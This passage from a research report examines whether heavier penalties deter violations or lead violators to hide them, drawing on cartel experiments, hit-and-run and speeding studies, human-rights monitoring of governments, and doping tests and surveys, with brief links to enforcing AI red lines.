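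Rewards for reporting produced the lowest prices, but participants tried to form cartels somewhat more often than under leniency. In 118 of 120 cases, a member reported the cartel in the period it began. Participants were mostly luring partners into cartels to collect the reward. Paying for reports can therefore increase recorded breaches by prompting some of them.

In this experiment the fine was 200 or nothing. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) studied the size of the fine in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, and found that under leniency a high fine was the main determinant of deterrence. It had a strong effect even when the authority had no chance of detecting a cartel by itself, because a partner could still report the cartel. So when a breach needs accomplices, a large penalty need not drive people into safer secrecy if any one of them can escape it by reporting the others.

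### Cartel leniency outside the laboratory

Most wealthy countries now use leniency as their main tool for finding cartels, and convictions have risen dramatically. Bigoni and colleagues point out that the rise is not proof that there are fewer cartels. A very generous programme could bring in many confessions while making it safer to form a cartel.

The number of undiscovered cartels is unknown, so statisticians have studied how the number and duration of discovered ones change over time. If a leniency programme only exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump and stay high. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall, because there are fewer left to find. Bigoni and colleagues report that, by this kind of reasoning, Miller (2009) found that the United States' 1993 leniency reform increased both detection and deterrence, while Brenner (2009) found no significant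 increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its programme in 1996.

Unlike the European result, the American one matches the laboratory experiment. Both depend on inferences about undetected cartels, and a later fall in discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels had got better at hiding. Neither study measured prices, so we can't tell from them whether the surviving cartels overcharged more, as those in the experiment did.

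### Drivers who flee

Hit-and-runs are unusually useful for studying concealment because they leave behind a victim or a damaged car, so the police can count the drivers who fled even if they never catch them. In the United States, drivers fled about 15 percent of police-reported crashes in recent years, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes* (2026).

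A drunk driver has a particular reason to flee a crash, since alcohol disappears from the blood within hours. French and Gumus (2024), in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, describe the driver who killed the Miami cyclist Aaron Cohen in 2012 and turned himself in 17 hours later. By then a blood test was no longer reliable, though the police found evidence that he had been drinking. At the time, a drunk driver in Florida faced a lighter penalty for fleeing a fatal crash than for staying and being charged with drunk driving. Texas had a similar gap until 2013, with maximum prison terms of 10 years for fleeing and 20 years for killing someone while driving drunk.

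Richard Theroux and John Umbeck studied one of the earlier crackdowns on drunk driving, which Ohio began in March 1983. Until then, a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10 percent created only a presumption of drunkenness, which defendants could rebut, for example by blaming a sprained ankle for failing the roadside test. Under the new law, the reading was enough to convict. The minimum penalties hardly changed, so the reform mainly made punishment more likely for drivers who stayed at the scene.

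In *Drunken Driving, Hit-and-Runs, and Bribery*, Theroux and Umbeck found both deterrence and hiding in more than 450,000 accident reports. With the time of day, road conditions and other factors held constant, the probability that a driver in an accident had been drinking fell by about 20 percent. Hit-and-runs by drivers who had been drinking rose by about 8 percent, while those by sober drivers fell by 15 percent. Hit-and-runs by drinking drivers therefore rose by about 27 percent relative to those by sober drivers.

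The sober drivers are a sensible control group, since the new law gave them no extra reason to flee. But the police could judge whether a driver had been drinking only if they found the driver, which they did in about a third of cases, so the data omit the most successful concealers. Officers who knew that a reading was now enough to convict may also have looked harder for signs of alcohol in the drivers they caught, which would bias the results in the other direction. The data end in June 1983, less than four months after the reform, so they cannot show whether either change lasted.

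Theroux and Umbeck also looked for drivers who paid a witness to report an accident late. They expected such bribes to make late reports of minor, remote, night-time accidents mention alcohol less often. The share mentioning alcohol fell from 35 of 70 to 4 of 13, but they drew no firm conclusion from so few cases. A driver can also delay a report without bribing anyone. They warned that raising the penalty for fleeing, the obvious remedy, might make bribery more attractive.

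French and Gumus examined a larger change, the lowering of the legal blood alcohol limit in American states to 0.08 percent, in most cases from 0.10. They compared deaths in all 50 states from 1982 to 2008, controlling for other traffic laws, national year-to-year changes and each state's own trend. Adopting the lower limit was associated with an 8.3 percent rise in hit-and-run deaths, or about 122 more a year nationwide. Other road deaths did not change. The lower limit was thus accompanied by more concealment and no visible gain in safety, whereas in Ohio some concealment had accompanied a substantial fall in drunk driving.

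This result is tentative, and it concerns a stricter limit, which made more drivers punishable, rather than a heavier penalty for the same conduct. The rise came from the 32 states that changed their limits under federal pressure after 2000. Many of them also stepped up roadside checks in those years, so enforcement may have mattered more than the limit. French and Gumus attributed the rise to drinkers but were surprised that it appeared by day as well as by night, and they had no reliable data on whether the fleeing drivers were drunk. Their earlier analysis, covering 1990 to 2010, put the rise at 13 to 16 percent, so the estimate also depends on the period and method.

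Death counts also combine how often drivers flee with the consequences of fleeing. An abandoned victim may die of injuries they could have survived with prompt help, so even a modest increase in fleeing could cause a larger increase in fatal hit-and-runs.

If drivers flee crashes because they fear the consequences of staying, milder consequences should lead more of them to stay. *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?* examined what happened when states began to issue licences to undocumented migrants, who then had less to fear from waiting for the police. The rate of traffic deaths did not change significantly, but the share of those deaths that were hit-and-runs fell by between 20 and more than 50 percent, depending on the method. Because the death rate was stable, safer driving alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The estimates vary too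 widely to rely on any one figure, but even the smallest is well above zero.

Governments can also raise the penalties for fleeing itself. Italy did so twice, and Castriota and Tonin (2019), in *Stay or Flee?*, found no significant difference in how often drivers fled immediately before and immediately after each reform. They used records of every Italian road accident that injured or killed someone from 1996 to 2016, more than 4.5 million accidents. In 2003, the maximum prison sentence for fleeing rose from 3 months to 12, and the maximum alternative fine rose from €310 to €2,500. From 2016, fleeing after a death or serious injury added between one third and two thirds to the sentence, with a minimum of five years in total.

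Drivers did respond to darkness. Castriota and Tonin compared the same hours of the day just before and just after the clocks changed, when commuters were on the same roads but in different light. Drivers were around 20 percent more likely to flee in the dark, when witnesses find it harder to read a number plate. In case changed sleep patterns were responsible, Castriota and Tonin also checked neighbouring hours that stayed light or dark throughout.

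The null result applies only to the short term, because both reforms covered the whole country and left no group of drivers for comparison. Many drivers may not have heard of the change. The share of these accidents in which drivers fled rose from about 0.4 percent in the early 2000s to almost 1 percent in 2016, but nobody knows what it would have been without the reforms. The Italian drivers also had to decide in seconds and under great stress, so they are a poor guide to how people behave when they plan a breach in advance.

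### Drivers who name someone else

Speeding drivers can conceal their offence by having someone else named as the driver. In the Australian state of Queensland, the registered owner of a speeding car has 28 days to nominate another person as the driver. That person then takes both the fine and the demerit points, and a driver who reaches 12 points within three years can lose their licence. A false nomination is a crime. In July 2022 Queensland raised its speeding fines sharply, and it also raised the points from one to three for drivers 11 or 12 kilometres per hour over the limit.

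Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, used this difference to measure offending and possible hiding separately. They measured reoffending with fixed cameras, which photograph the driver's face and make a false nomination risky. Among drivers caught at 11 or 12 kilometres per hour over the limit, the share who committed another speeding offence within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 34.8 percent. Reoffending did not change where only the fine had risen.

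The analysis of nominations focuses on mobile cameras, which often photograph the car from behind. Before the reform, owners nominated someone else for about 1.6 percent of these offences. Afterwards, the rate rose by between 0.5 and 1 percentage points in the group facing extra points. It did not rise significantly where only the fine had changed, or for fixed cameras. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that for every thousand drivers caught in that speed band, between 5 and 10 more shifted the blame and 46 fewer offended again.

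The estimate of blame-shifting is the weaker of the two. Using their main method and time window, Gauriot and Wisniewska found no statistically significant jump in nominations on the day of the reform (p = 0.112), though they did find one with a wide range of other windows. They suggest that drivers learned only gradually what the new points meant and how to avoid them. They also could not distinguish false nominations from true ones. An owner who used to pay a small fine when his daughter was caught speeding may have started truthfully naming her once the offence carried three points. If that explained the increase, nominations should also have risen for fixed cameras. They did not clearly rise there, but those estimates are noisy.

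The fall in reoffending is open to a similar doubt, since drivers who learn where the cameras are will also appear to have reformed. The same doubt applies to *Punishment and Deterrence*, which compares drivers just above and just below the blood-alcohol thresholds at which American penalties increase. Drivers just over the legal limit were up to 2 percentage points, or 17 percent, less likely to reoffend, and those just over the threshold for aggravated drunk driving were a further percentage point less likely. This is strong evidence that punishment changes behaviour, because drivers on either side of a threshold had drunk almost the same amount. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of driving sober from the effect of taking more care not to attract the police.

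### Where the laboratory and the road agree and clash

In both settings, punishment can deter some people while changing how the rest offend. Cartels became rarer and more disciplined. Ohio drivers drank less, but those who had been drinking fled more often. Deterrence was the larger effect in Ohio and probably in Queensland. For the lower alcohol limit, however, French and Gumus found more fleeing and no offsetting fall in other deaths.

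In these studies, people also pay close attention to whether anyone can identify them. Italian drivers fled more often in the dark, and vehicle owners in Queensland named other drivers where the camera could not capture a face. Gauriot and Wisniewska review tax research that shows the same pattern. Taxpayers evade almost no tax on income that a third party also reports, but they evade a substantial amount on income that only they declare. In the cartel experiments, the third party who could report a violator was an accomplice.

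The laboratory and Queensland results differ on how many offenders hide. More than half of the laboratory thieves paid for concealment, while even after the reform fewer than 3 percent of the speeding offences recorded by Queensland's mobile cameras led to a nomination, and some of those nominations were honest. The thieves only had to enter a number on a screen, whereas a driver who wants to shift the blame has to find a friend willing to take the points and then commit a second crime. People probably hide less readily outside the laboratory, because the experiment removed most of what makes hiding difficult.

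The findings on severity also conflict. A high fine was a powerful deterrent in the cartel experiments, but higher fines alone had no measurable effect in Queensland, and neither did longer sentences for fleeing in Italy. This may be partly because the students in the experiments had just read the rules, whereas two thirds of drivers in a government survey could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket a year after Queensland's reform. A company that considers a breach for months and has lawyers to explain the penalty is more like the students in this respect.

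Among drivers, the exception was the group that faced extra demerit points as well as a higher fine. These drivers offended less, and theirs was the only group in which nominations of another driver appeared to rise. If a penalty is too weak to be worth evading, it may not deter offending either.

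## Governments that changed their methods under monitoring

Unlike cartels and drunk drivers, governments seldom face an authority that can fine or imprison them. Yet AI red lines would bind governments as well as companies, and some proposed bans, such as those on mass surveillance and on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, mainly concern things governments do. The best evidence on how governments respond when others see their abuses comes from research on human rights. Activists, journalists and UN bodies have watched governments more closely since the 1970s, and political scientists have studied whether those governments stopped abusing people or only changed their methods.

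### Torture that leaves no marks

In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali argued that public monitoring pushed interrogators towards methods that leave few marks on the body, such as electric shocks and waterboarding. A victim with no scars to show a doctor or a judge has only their own account, which officials can deny.

Rejali bases his argument partly on a comparison of democracies and dictatorships. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Torture and Democracy*, he said that clean methods, which leave no marks, first emerged in democracies because the public watched officials closely. Dictatorships that tortured with water had mostly preferred to boil people. *Civic power and violence* (Rejali, 2004) argues that dictators generally gain nothing from violence without marks, because they may want bloody traces in every public square to intimidate everyone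 else.

A comparison over time is more informative because it separates the effect of monitoring from that of democracy. As monitoring spread worldwide from the 1970s, authoritarian states also adopted stealthy methods. In *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (Harper's, 2008), Rejali singled out dictators allied with democracies, who realized that their legitimacy and foreign aid depended on appearing to respect human rights. To test rival explanations, he mapped torture by technique instead of by country, following electric torture from 1890 onwards. He rejected ideology, culture and scientific efficiency as explanations for how methods spread. Training did matter, because soldiers who had learned stealthy techniques took them into later jobs as police officers and prison guards.

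In the four-choice model, the publicity benefit of leaving a mutilated body in a public square is the fear it creates. A government that mainly wants to frighten its population loses most of that benefit if it hides the torture. A government that wants a false confession can get it just as well in secret, so it is more likely to respond to monitoring by changing its technique.

This history shows how torturers changed their methods, but not whether they tortured more or fewer people. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, think Rejali comes closer to saying that monitoring failed than that it did net harm. Rejali also found the change somewhat encouraging, because democratic leaders who take the trouble to avoid leaving scars must fear that voters would act if they saw the scars.

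### From killings to disappearances

In an enforced disappearance, officials or people working for them seize someone and then refuse to admit it or to say what happened. The victim is often dead, but relatives can prove very little because they have no body and often no witness.

In *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* (2015), Caroline Payne and Rodwan Abouharb studied whether a treaty encourages forced disappearances. The covenant guarantees rights such as liberty and security, and the UN monitors the countries that join it. Abouharb wrote in The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise* that governments that had joined were more likely than others to switch from killing opponents openly to making them disappear. He attributes this to the scrutiny that joining invites, which makes an obvious killing a liability. A government that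 uses disappearances can deny involvement while boasting that its record on killings has improved.

This is the statistical finding on governments that comes closest to showing that penalties produce concealment, because the government may be committing much the same act and hiding the body. But governments choose whether to join a treaty, and those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that made a switch to disappearances more likely anyway. Disappearance was also used before the covenant existed, including by the Nazis under their "Night and Fog" decree. Abouharb's recent examples, including at least 1,700 people reported missing in Egypt since 2015, come from countries that have joined the covenant, but most countries have joined it.

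Public criticism may have a similar effect. Courtenay Conrad and Jacqueline DeMeritt found in 2014 that political rights deteriorated in countries that the UN had shamed specifically for torture. They later examined condemnations by the UN's main human rights body and found that criticism of one kind of physical abuse was associated with less of that abuse and more of others. They suggested that criticism makes one tactic riskier for the government while emboldening its opponents, which gives it more reason to repress them by other means. They hesitated to call the relationship causal. The UN singled out one type of abuse in only 17 percent of the cases in which it condemned a country for physical abuse in a given year, so the effect of naming a particular abuse is hard to isolate.

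Governments sometimes replace one abuse with another without hiding it. For example, a government may stop killing its critics and imprison them instead, which may be just as visible and is usually less severe.

### Two trends do not prove a switch

Strezhnev and colleagues questioned the usual way of showing that governments substitute one abuse for another. Researchers typically find that a treaty or campaign coincides with better protection of one right and worse protection of another, and infer that governments replaced one abuse with the other. But if a treaty led ten countries to allow more protests and ten different countries to make more people disappear, the averages would show both trends even though no government had switched. A government might also become more repressive out of anger at the treaty itself, without having conceded anything first.

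Emilie Hafner-Burton (2008) studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and suggested that governments offset improvements in political rights with more killing, torture, imprisonment and disappearance. A retest of this and another well-known study used 2,173 country-years (one country in one year) from 1984 to 2001. It measured shaming by the number of press releases and background reports that Amnesty International issued about a country.

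More shaming brought no statistically significant improvement in political rights, so governments had no improvement to offset. Physical abuse appeared to get worse when the analysis accounted for one previous year of abuse, but the effect was no longer significant when it accounted for three. This is probably because Amnesty writes more about countries whose conduct has been getting worse for some time.

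The other study, by Yonatan Lupu (2013), was about the same covenant as Payne and Abouharb's. Strezhnev and colleagues found that countries that had ratified the covenant scored 0.06 higher on freedom of association and 0.05 lower on disappearances, on a scale from 0 (frequent violations) to 2 (none reported). Both differences are statistically significant but small.

They then estimated how far the improvement in freedom of association had caused the increase in disappearances. Assuming the covenant affected disappearances in no other way, the estimate suggested substitution but was not statistically significant (p = 0.177). The result was significant only if they assumed that, apart from this effect, the covenant reduced disappearances by more than it improved freedom of association. That assumption is implausible under Lupu's theory, which holds that courts can enforce freedom of speech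 and assembly more easily because evidence of violations is easier to obtain.

The retests show that the case for substitution was weak, but they do not show that substitution is rare. Strezhnev and colleagues acknowledged that their method sacrifices some statistical power, so it could miss a modest effect. They also did not retest Payne and Abouharb's result or the later one by Conrad and DeMeritt. Both results concern changes of tactic by individual governments, so the problem of averages affects them less. They can still be biased by selection, because governments choose which treaties to join and critics choose which governments to criticize. Repressive governments also tend to commit several kinds of abuse together instead of trading one for another, which is a general reason to doubt substitution.

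### Scrutiny assigned by lottery

Other researchers have found that outside pressure helps. Amanda Murdie and her co-author Davis reported in openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* that public criticism by human rights organizations improves governments' conduct, but only under the right conditions. They looked at whether a country had its own rights groups and whether outsiders were also pressing its government. Creamer and Simmons (2019) linked governments' self-reports under the Convention Against Torture to action on the treaty at home, partly through the work of civil society. The political scientist Rochelle Terman, by contrast, found that shaming often makes governments behave worse, according to CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*. That would be defiance, which is usually public, rather than concealment.

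These disagreements are hard to settle when critics choose their targets. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, avoided much of this problem by studying UN human rights reviews, whose order the UN decided by lottery in September 2007. Every UN member undergoes this review periodically. Other governments question its delegation for three and a half hours and make about 150 recommendations on average. Because of the lottery, countries under review in a given year should resemble the others, apart from the review. Schmidt compared how governments acted in review years with how they acted in other years from 2008 to 2020.

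| Share of countries per year that | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Began trying their own officials for abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Created a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Governments under review did more of what would look good to the reviewers. In October 2013, Israel's delegation announced at its review that a group of Palestinian prisoners would go free that night. But governments also avoided truth commissions, which investigate past abuses and can turn up new evidence. At the usual rate, governments would have created new commissions in about seven review years, but they did so in only one. Schmidt interprets this as an effort to keep incriminating evidence from coming out. The effect was strongest where courts placed few limits on the government.

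The truth commission result is based on only 29 cases. It also became less certain in a stricter test that held fixed the review dates of 56 countries, because their year depended on membership of the UN Human Rights Council rather than on the draw. If the result is right, these governments hid past abuses by declining to investigate them, which takes less effort than destroying records and is much harder to condemn. A company that chose not to test its AI system for a forbidden behaviour would be acting similarly.

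Schmidt found that reviews did not change torture, political killings or overall respect for human rights, at least in the short run. But every country is eventually reviewed, so the lottery can show only the effect of being reviewed in one year instead of another, not how governments would behave without monitoring.

### When better reporting looks like more secrecy

Researchers usually score countries by reading annual reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. The scores therefore depend on what monitors look for and manage to find, as well as on what governments do.

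Monitors had to learn to count disappearances. In a University of Michigan history of human rights standards, José Zalaquett describes how disappearance came to be treated as a violation in its own right. Zalaquett had led a Chilean organization that went to court on behalf of people missing under the Pinochet dictatorship. The UN began collecting cases of disappearance in 1980.

Suppose a government secretly seizes and kills 100 people every year. At first, monitors hear about 10 of them. Later, families find lawyers and learn where to send complaints, and monitors hear about 60. Recorded disappearances increase sixfold, although the government's conduct has not changed. Open killings leave bodies, so monitors may have counted most of them from the start. In the records, the government would then falsely appear to have shifted from open killings to secret disappearances.

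The same thing could happen when a country joins a treaty. If the covenant brings closer scrutiny, as Abouharb says, it may also reveal disappearances that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which could produce some or all of the pattern that he and Payne found. Disappearances can also be undercounted, because a government that becomes better at making people disappear leaves less for monitors to report, and nobody knows which error is larger.

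The UN had 45,120 active disappearance cases from 91 countries in September 2017, but a case stays active until somebody resolves it, so the total can grow even in a year with few new disappearances. According to The Conversation, the number of countries with 50 or more cases in a year rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015. This is better evidence that disappearances increased, since reporting standards probably changed little in three years, but it does not show that those governments had previously killed people openly.

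If governments did switch to disappearances because killings had begun to bring serious consequences, one response is to attach serious consequences to disappearances as well. The UN adopted a separate convention against disappearances in 2006, but only 78 countries had ratified it by 2026, according to JURIST's *A quiet twilight* (2026).

### How states differ from the violators in the model

A court can fine a company that breaks the law but ordinarily can't fine a government. In human rights, Schmidt notes, naming and shaming is typically the only means of enforcement. Governments lose aid, votes or standing over what others can see, whether or not anyone has proved it, so they have a strong reason to care about appearances. The penalty also depends on a government's allies, because diplomats' recommendations at the UN reviews reflect their countries' relations with the government under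 review. A state with powerful allies may lose little even for a breach that everyone knows about.

Governments also control much of the evidence. They run the police and prisons and decide whether an official inquiry takes place. In the four-choice model, hiding is easy for them and seldom fails, so only a very large penalty would make them obey. But this control can end. Chile later set up a truth commission, and Zalaquett served on it.

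The violator in the model is a single decision-maker, whereas a government is many people with different aims. Leaders often delegate abuses so that they can deny knowing about them, and the officials who carry them out then protect themselves from oversight. Other abuses result from poor training or overloaded courts. A president who sincerely wants to obey a treaty may therefore be unable to stop the violations quickly, or even learn of them all, and penalizing the president would do little to help with either.

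Finally, some governments want rivals to know about their weapons, because a secret weapon cannot deter an attack. If a government let an AI system launch its nuclear weapons to convince rivals that it would retaliate even if its leaders were dead, keeping the arrangement secret would defeat the purpose. Suppose a state has the same costs and private gain as the company in the earlier illustration, but publicity is worth 20 to it instead of 4. The company stops announcing the breach at a penalty of 5.7, but the state would announce it at penalties up to about 25.6 and hide it only at higher penalties.

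A state may also be able to avoid the choice by letting its rivals' intelligence services discover the breach while denying it in public. It would keep most of the deterrent value, and the rivals might be unable to prove the breach to anyone else without exposing their sources.

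## Doping in sport: open use, hidden use and longer bans

Athletes don't control the evidence of their violations the way governments usually do, because officials can take urine or blood samples without warning and store them for years. Cyclists also talked about using drugs before anyone punished them for it, so sport allows a rough comparison between a period without penalties and one with severe penalties.

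### Before the tests

In the mid-twentieth century, some of the most famous cyclists spoke about drugs with little embarrassment. Fausto Coppi, who won the Tour de France in 1949 and 1952, told an interviewer that he took stimulants whenever he needed them, and that he needed them nearly all the time. Jacques Anquetil, who won it five times between 1957 and 1964, said in a television debate with a government minister that only a fool would imagine anyone could ride from Bordeaux to Paris on water alone.

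Until 1965 France had no law against stimulants in sport, so a rider who spoke openly about using them there was not admitting an offence. That June, a new law made it an offence to use stimulants knowingly in competition. Testing began at about the same time. The English chemist Arnold Beckett helped to develop a test for amphetamines, which officials first used at the 1965 Tour of Britain, according to The Conversation's *Tougher rules on drugs in sport won't help detect more doping*.

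The riders at first protested in public. Doctors took samples at the Tour de France in Bordeaux in 1966, and the next day the riders got off their bicycles and walked. In September 1967 Anquetil beat the world record for the distance ridden in an hour but refused to give a urine sample at the track. The sport's governing body would not recognize the record.

Riders may have kept doping openly, rather than hiding it or stopping, because the penalties were light. As late as 1979, Joop Zoetemelk tested positive during the Tour de France, took a ten-minute time penalty and still finished second. Lance Armstrong had far more to lose and denied doping for more than a decade. He confessed in January 2013, a few months after he was banned for life and stripped of his seven Tour titles.

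The change from Anquetil's candour to Armstrong's denials fits the idea that penalties silence violators, but other things changed too. The British rider Tom Simpson collapsed and died during the 1967 Tour after taking amphetamines, and it became harder to treat doping lightly. Sponsors also put more money into the sport, so riders and teams had more to lose from a scandal. Moreover, a few famous riders are a poor guide to what the rest of the field said or took.

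Some of the secrecy is older than the bans. In the 1890s the British trainer Choppy Warburton gave his cyclists a drink from a small bottle and kept its contents to himself. A trainer whose mixture works has a reason to hide the recipe from rivals even when the mixture is legal, so secrecy under a ban does not prove that the ban caused it.

### Cheats whom the first test missed

Most Olympic athletes now compete under the World Anti-Doping Code, which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) first adopted in 2003. WADA and its partners collect hundreds of thousands of samples a year, but a clean result is weak evidence that an athlete is not doping. Lauritzen and Solheim (2024) explain in *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* that some substances are detectable only for a short time, tests for others are not very sensitive, and athletes can often predict when the testers will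 come. They cite one estimate that uncovering all doping would take 16 to 50 samples per athlete per year.

The most direct evidence of hidden doping comes from samples that passed their first test. Anti-doping organizations may keep a sample for up to ten years and test it again when laboratories have better methods. According to *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, retests exposed 61 weightlifters who had competed at the 2008 and 2012 Olympics, including 34 who had originally won medals. Retests also exposed 57 percent of the 134 violations that changed medal results at the Summer Games between 1968 and 2012.

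This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, and it concerns the most closely watched athletes in the world. It shows that the record at the time of the competition can be badly wrong, since the original tests and investigations missed more than half of the medal-changing violations now known. It cannot show how common doping is, because laboratories choose which samples to retest and still find only what they know how to look for.

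Retesting also affects the choice between hiding and obeying. An athlete who can evade this year's tests still has to worry about those used ten years from now, which nobody can yet plan around. In the four-choice model, retesting raises the chance of catching a violator who hides, which is usually the hardest quantity for an authority to change.

### How an anonymous survey estimates doping

Researchers have to ask athletes about doping to estimate how many do it, but an athlete who has hidden drug use from testers may well hide it from researchers too. Randomized-response surveys try to solve this by adding chance to the answers, so that no individual "yes" shows that the athlete doped.

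In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used this method at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew whose birthday it was, so only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

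Suppose 900 athletes take part, and roughly two thirds of them, or 600, get the doping question while the other 300 get the birthday question. About 150 of the 300 will say yes, because about half of all birthdays fall in the first half of the year. If 390 athletes say yes in total, the other 240 must have been answering the doping question. The estimated doping rate is then 240 out of 600, or 40 percent, although nobody can tell which athletes the 240 are.

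The survey covered 2,167 athletes, and about 93 percent of those approached agreed to take part. An estimated 43.6 percent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 percent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. Testers at the same events found 2 positives among 440 athletes (0.5 percent) and 24 among 670 (3.6 percent), respectively.

A test covers only what is detectable in the body on one day, while the survey question covered a whole year. An athlete who doped in the winter and stopped well before the event could pass the test but would still count as a doper in the survey. Even so, if a year's doping barely shows up in a championship's test results, it is hidden for practical purposes.

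Ulrich and colleagues looked for ways the survey could have gone wrong. Dopers who lied or secretly switched to the birthday question would have lowered the estimate. Athletes who tapped answers at random would have pulled it towards 50 percent, which changes little when the estimate is already close to that. The more serious risk was that hurried athletes kept tapping "yes", since they had to tap it twice to start. Once the researchers removed at least the fastest 30 percent of answers, the estimates fell to 30 to 31 percent for Daegu and 45 to 49 percent for Doha, which they treated as cautious lower bounds.

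The survey was published nearly six years after it was conducted. WADA had paid for the work, and negotiations over who could authorize publication caused the delay, first between WADA and the International Association of Athletics Federations and then between the federation and the researchers. Some of the results reached The New York Times in 2013, and a British parliamentary committee put the manuscript online two years later. Whatever the motives in this case, an authority has an incentive to withhold estimates of the violators it misses, because they measure its own failure. The economic models of enforcement leave out this incentive.

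### The dispute over the 2011 figures

The researchers tried a second method at both events. Athletes saw five statements. Four were about birthdays, each true for about half of all people, and the fifth was that the athlete had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Athletes reported only how many were true. Zero and five shared a button, because an answer of five alone would have revealed that the athlete had doped.

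If nobody had doped, the average count would have been two, and each doper should have added one to the total. The averages were about 1.8 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, counting the shared button as zero. Taken literally, these figures mean that a negative percentage of the athletes had doped. Some athletes must have reported too few true statements, and researchers disagree about why.

Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked one of the low answers at random. They put this group at 32 percent in Daegu and 10 percent in Doha. After adjusting for this group, they estimated that 21.2 percent of athletes in Daegu and 10.6 percent in Doha had doped, far below the first method's estimates. Petróczi had also worked on the earlier study.

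The following year, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, reanalysed the same answers on the assumption that some athletes may have lost count, because they had to keep the total in their heads, or left out true statements on purpose. On this assumption, at least 36.7 percent of the athletes in Daegu and at least 39.9 percent of those in Doha had doped. If athletes left out the doping statement about as often as the birthday statements, the figures rise to 48.9 and 53.2 percent, close to those from the first method.

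| | World Championships, doping | Pan-Arab Games, doping | Pan-Arab Games, supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests at the event | 0.5% | 3.6% | – |
| Either/or question, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Either/or question, fastest answers removed | 30–31% | 45–49% | 64–65% |
| Count of true statements, 2022 analysis | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Count of true statements, 2023 analysis | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% | at least 55.3% |

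The two explanations fit the answers about equally well overall. The 2022 version fits Daegu better and the 2023 version fits Doha better, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which is right. Ulrich and colleagues showed that a good fit can be misleading. They invented 1,000 athletes, 55 percent of whom had doped, and had them count only three quarters of the true statements. The 2022 method fitted these answers well but estimated that only 11.2 percent had doped.

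The results for the control question about vitamins, minerals and herbal supplements are strong evidence against the low doping estimates. Other research puts supplement use among elite athletes at around 70 percent, and athletes have no reason to hide taking vitamins. An analysis that puts supplement use at only 8.6 percent has probably underestimated doping as well.

The high estimates are also open to question, because most other indirect surveys of elite athletes have produced figures between 0 and 25 percent. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those surveys mostly covered regional or national events, where there is less to gain from doping. But Petróczi and colleagues describe a study by James and others that used both the either/or question and the count with the same people. Both methods put use of supplements said to boost hormones at about 60 percent, but for doping the either/or question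 gave 55.4 percent and the count gave 12.8 percent. The level of competition cannot explain this gap, and the counting method evidently can produce a plausible figure for supplements.

Daegu had a large hidden group whichever estimate is right. The lowest estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.7 to 32.7 percent, and even the bottom of that range is about twenty times the rate of positive tests. The evidence is weaker for Doha, where the lowest estimate's interval of 1.8 to 19.4 percent includes the 3.6 percent who tested positive.

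### Newer surveys

In *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026) pooled 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. They estimated that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in samples covering several sports had doped in the past year and 22.6 percent had done so at some time. The pool includes both the 2018 and the 2022 figures for the Daegu and Doha events but not the 2023 reanalysis. It also mixes Olympians with university and schoolboy athletes, so it is unsurprising that its average is lower than Daegu's.

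In studies that checked whether participants followed the survey instructions, an average of 29 percent had not. Some may have been careless and others may have been protecting themselves, but researchers don't know whether dopers are more likely than others not to follow the instructions. Athletes who hide doping from testers may also hide it in surveys, even when guaranteed anonymity.

A simpler approach is to ask athletes directly. For *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,398 American athletes online in 2020, without recording their names or sports. Between 6.5 and 9.2 percent had used something prohibited in the past year without a medical exemption, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. By comparison, the US Anti-Doping Agency punished about 1 percent of the athletes it tested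 in 2021.

Much of this was probably not an attempt to win by cheating. The largest category was cannabis in competition, at 4.2 percent, and some athletes had exceeded the permitted dose of an asthma inhaler. Only 2.9 percent reported anything from the categories that include substances and methods used mainly for doping. But direct questions also miss people who are unwilling to confess. In a German study that Petróczi and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned athletes to a direct question or a randomized one. The direct question produced an estimate of 0.2 percent and the randomized one 6.8 percent.

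None of these surveys can distinguish athletes who stay silent about doping from those who actively hide it. In a sport with frequent testing, though, regular users are unlikely to avoid detection by luck alone.

### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, a one-day competition in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, reversed the usual incentives. The event allowed drugs that the Code bans, and its owner wanted people to know about them. Forty-two people took part in swimming, sprinting and strength events. Organizers said 38 of them had doped under medical supervision over eight weeks (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*).

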